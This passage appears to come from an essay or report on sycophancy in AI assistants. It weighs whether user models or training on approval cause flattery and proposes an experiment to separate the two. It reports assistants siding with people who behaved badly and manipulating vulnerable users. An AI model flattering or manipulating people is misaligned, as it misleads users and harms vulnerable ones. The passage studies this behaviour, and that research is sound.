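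Neither a user model nor training on approval accounts for all of these results. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly flattered people more when given user profiles, so knowing about a user doesn't have to make an assistant sycophantic. In 30 to 73 per cent of their replies without a profile, the models in Jain and colleagues' study sided with people who had behaved badly, so flattery doesn't require a detailed picture of the user. The more basic cause is probably what an assistant's training rewards, and the user model affects who gets flattered and how. Manipulation aimed at a vulnerable minority seems to require both a user model and training on approval, though the evidence comes mainly from one set of simulations.

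An experiment could separate the effects of the training objective and the user model. Researchers would train some copies of a model on users' immediate approval and others on a measure of how things turned out for those users. Each copy would then advise people with accurate notes about them, notes about somebody else, or no notes. If only the training objective caused flattery, the copies trained on approval would flatter people more, whichever notes they had. If only the user model caused it, accurate notes would increase flattery in both groups. If flattery required both, accurate notes would increase it only in the copies trained on approval. The researchers would need to report results for vulnerable users separately.

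Measuring how things turned out would be the hard part. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but a man who believes he has discovered faster-than-light travel may stay satisfied for months. A few weeks later, the researchers could ask both the woman who shouted at her sister and the sister herself whether they had made up.
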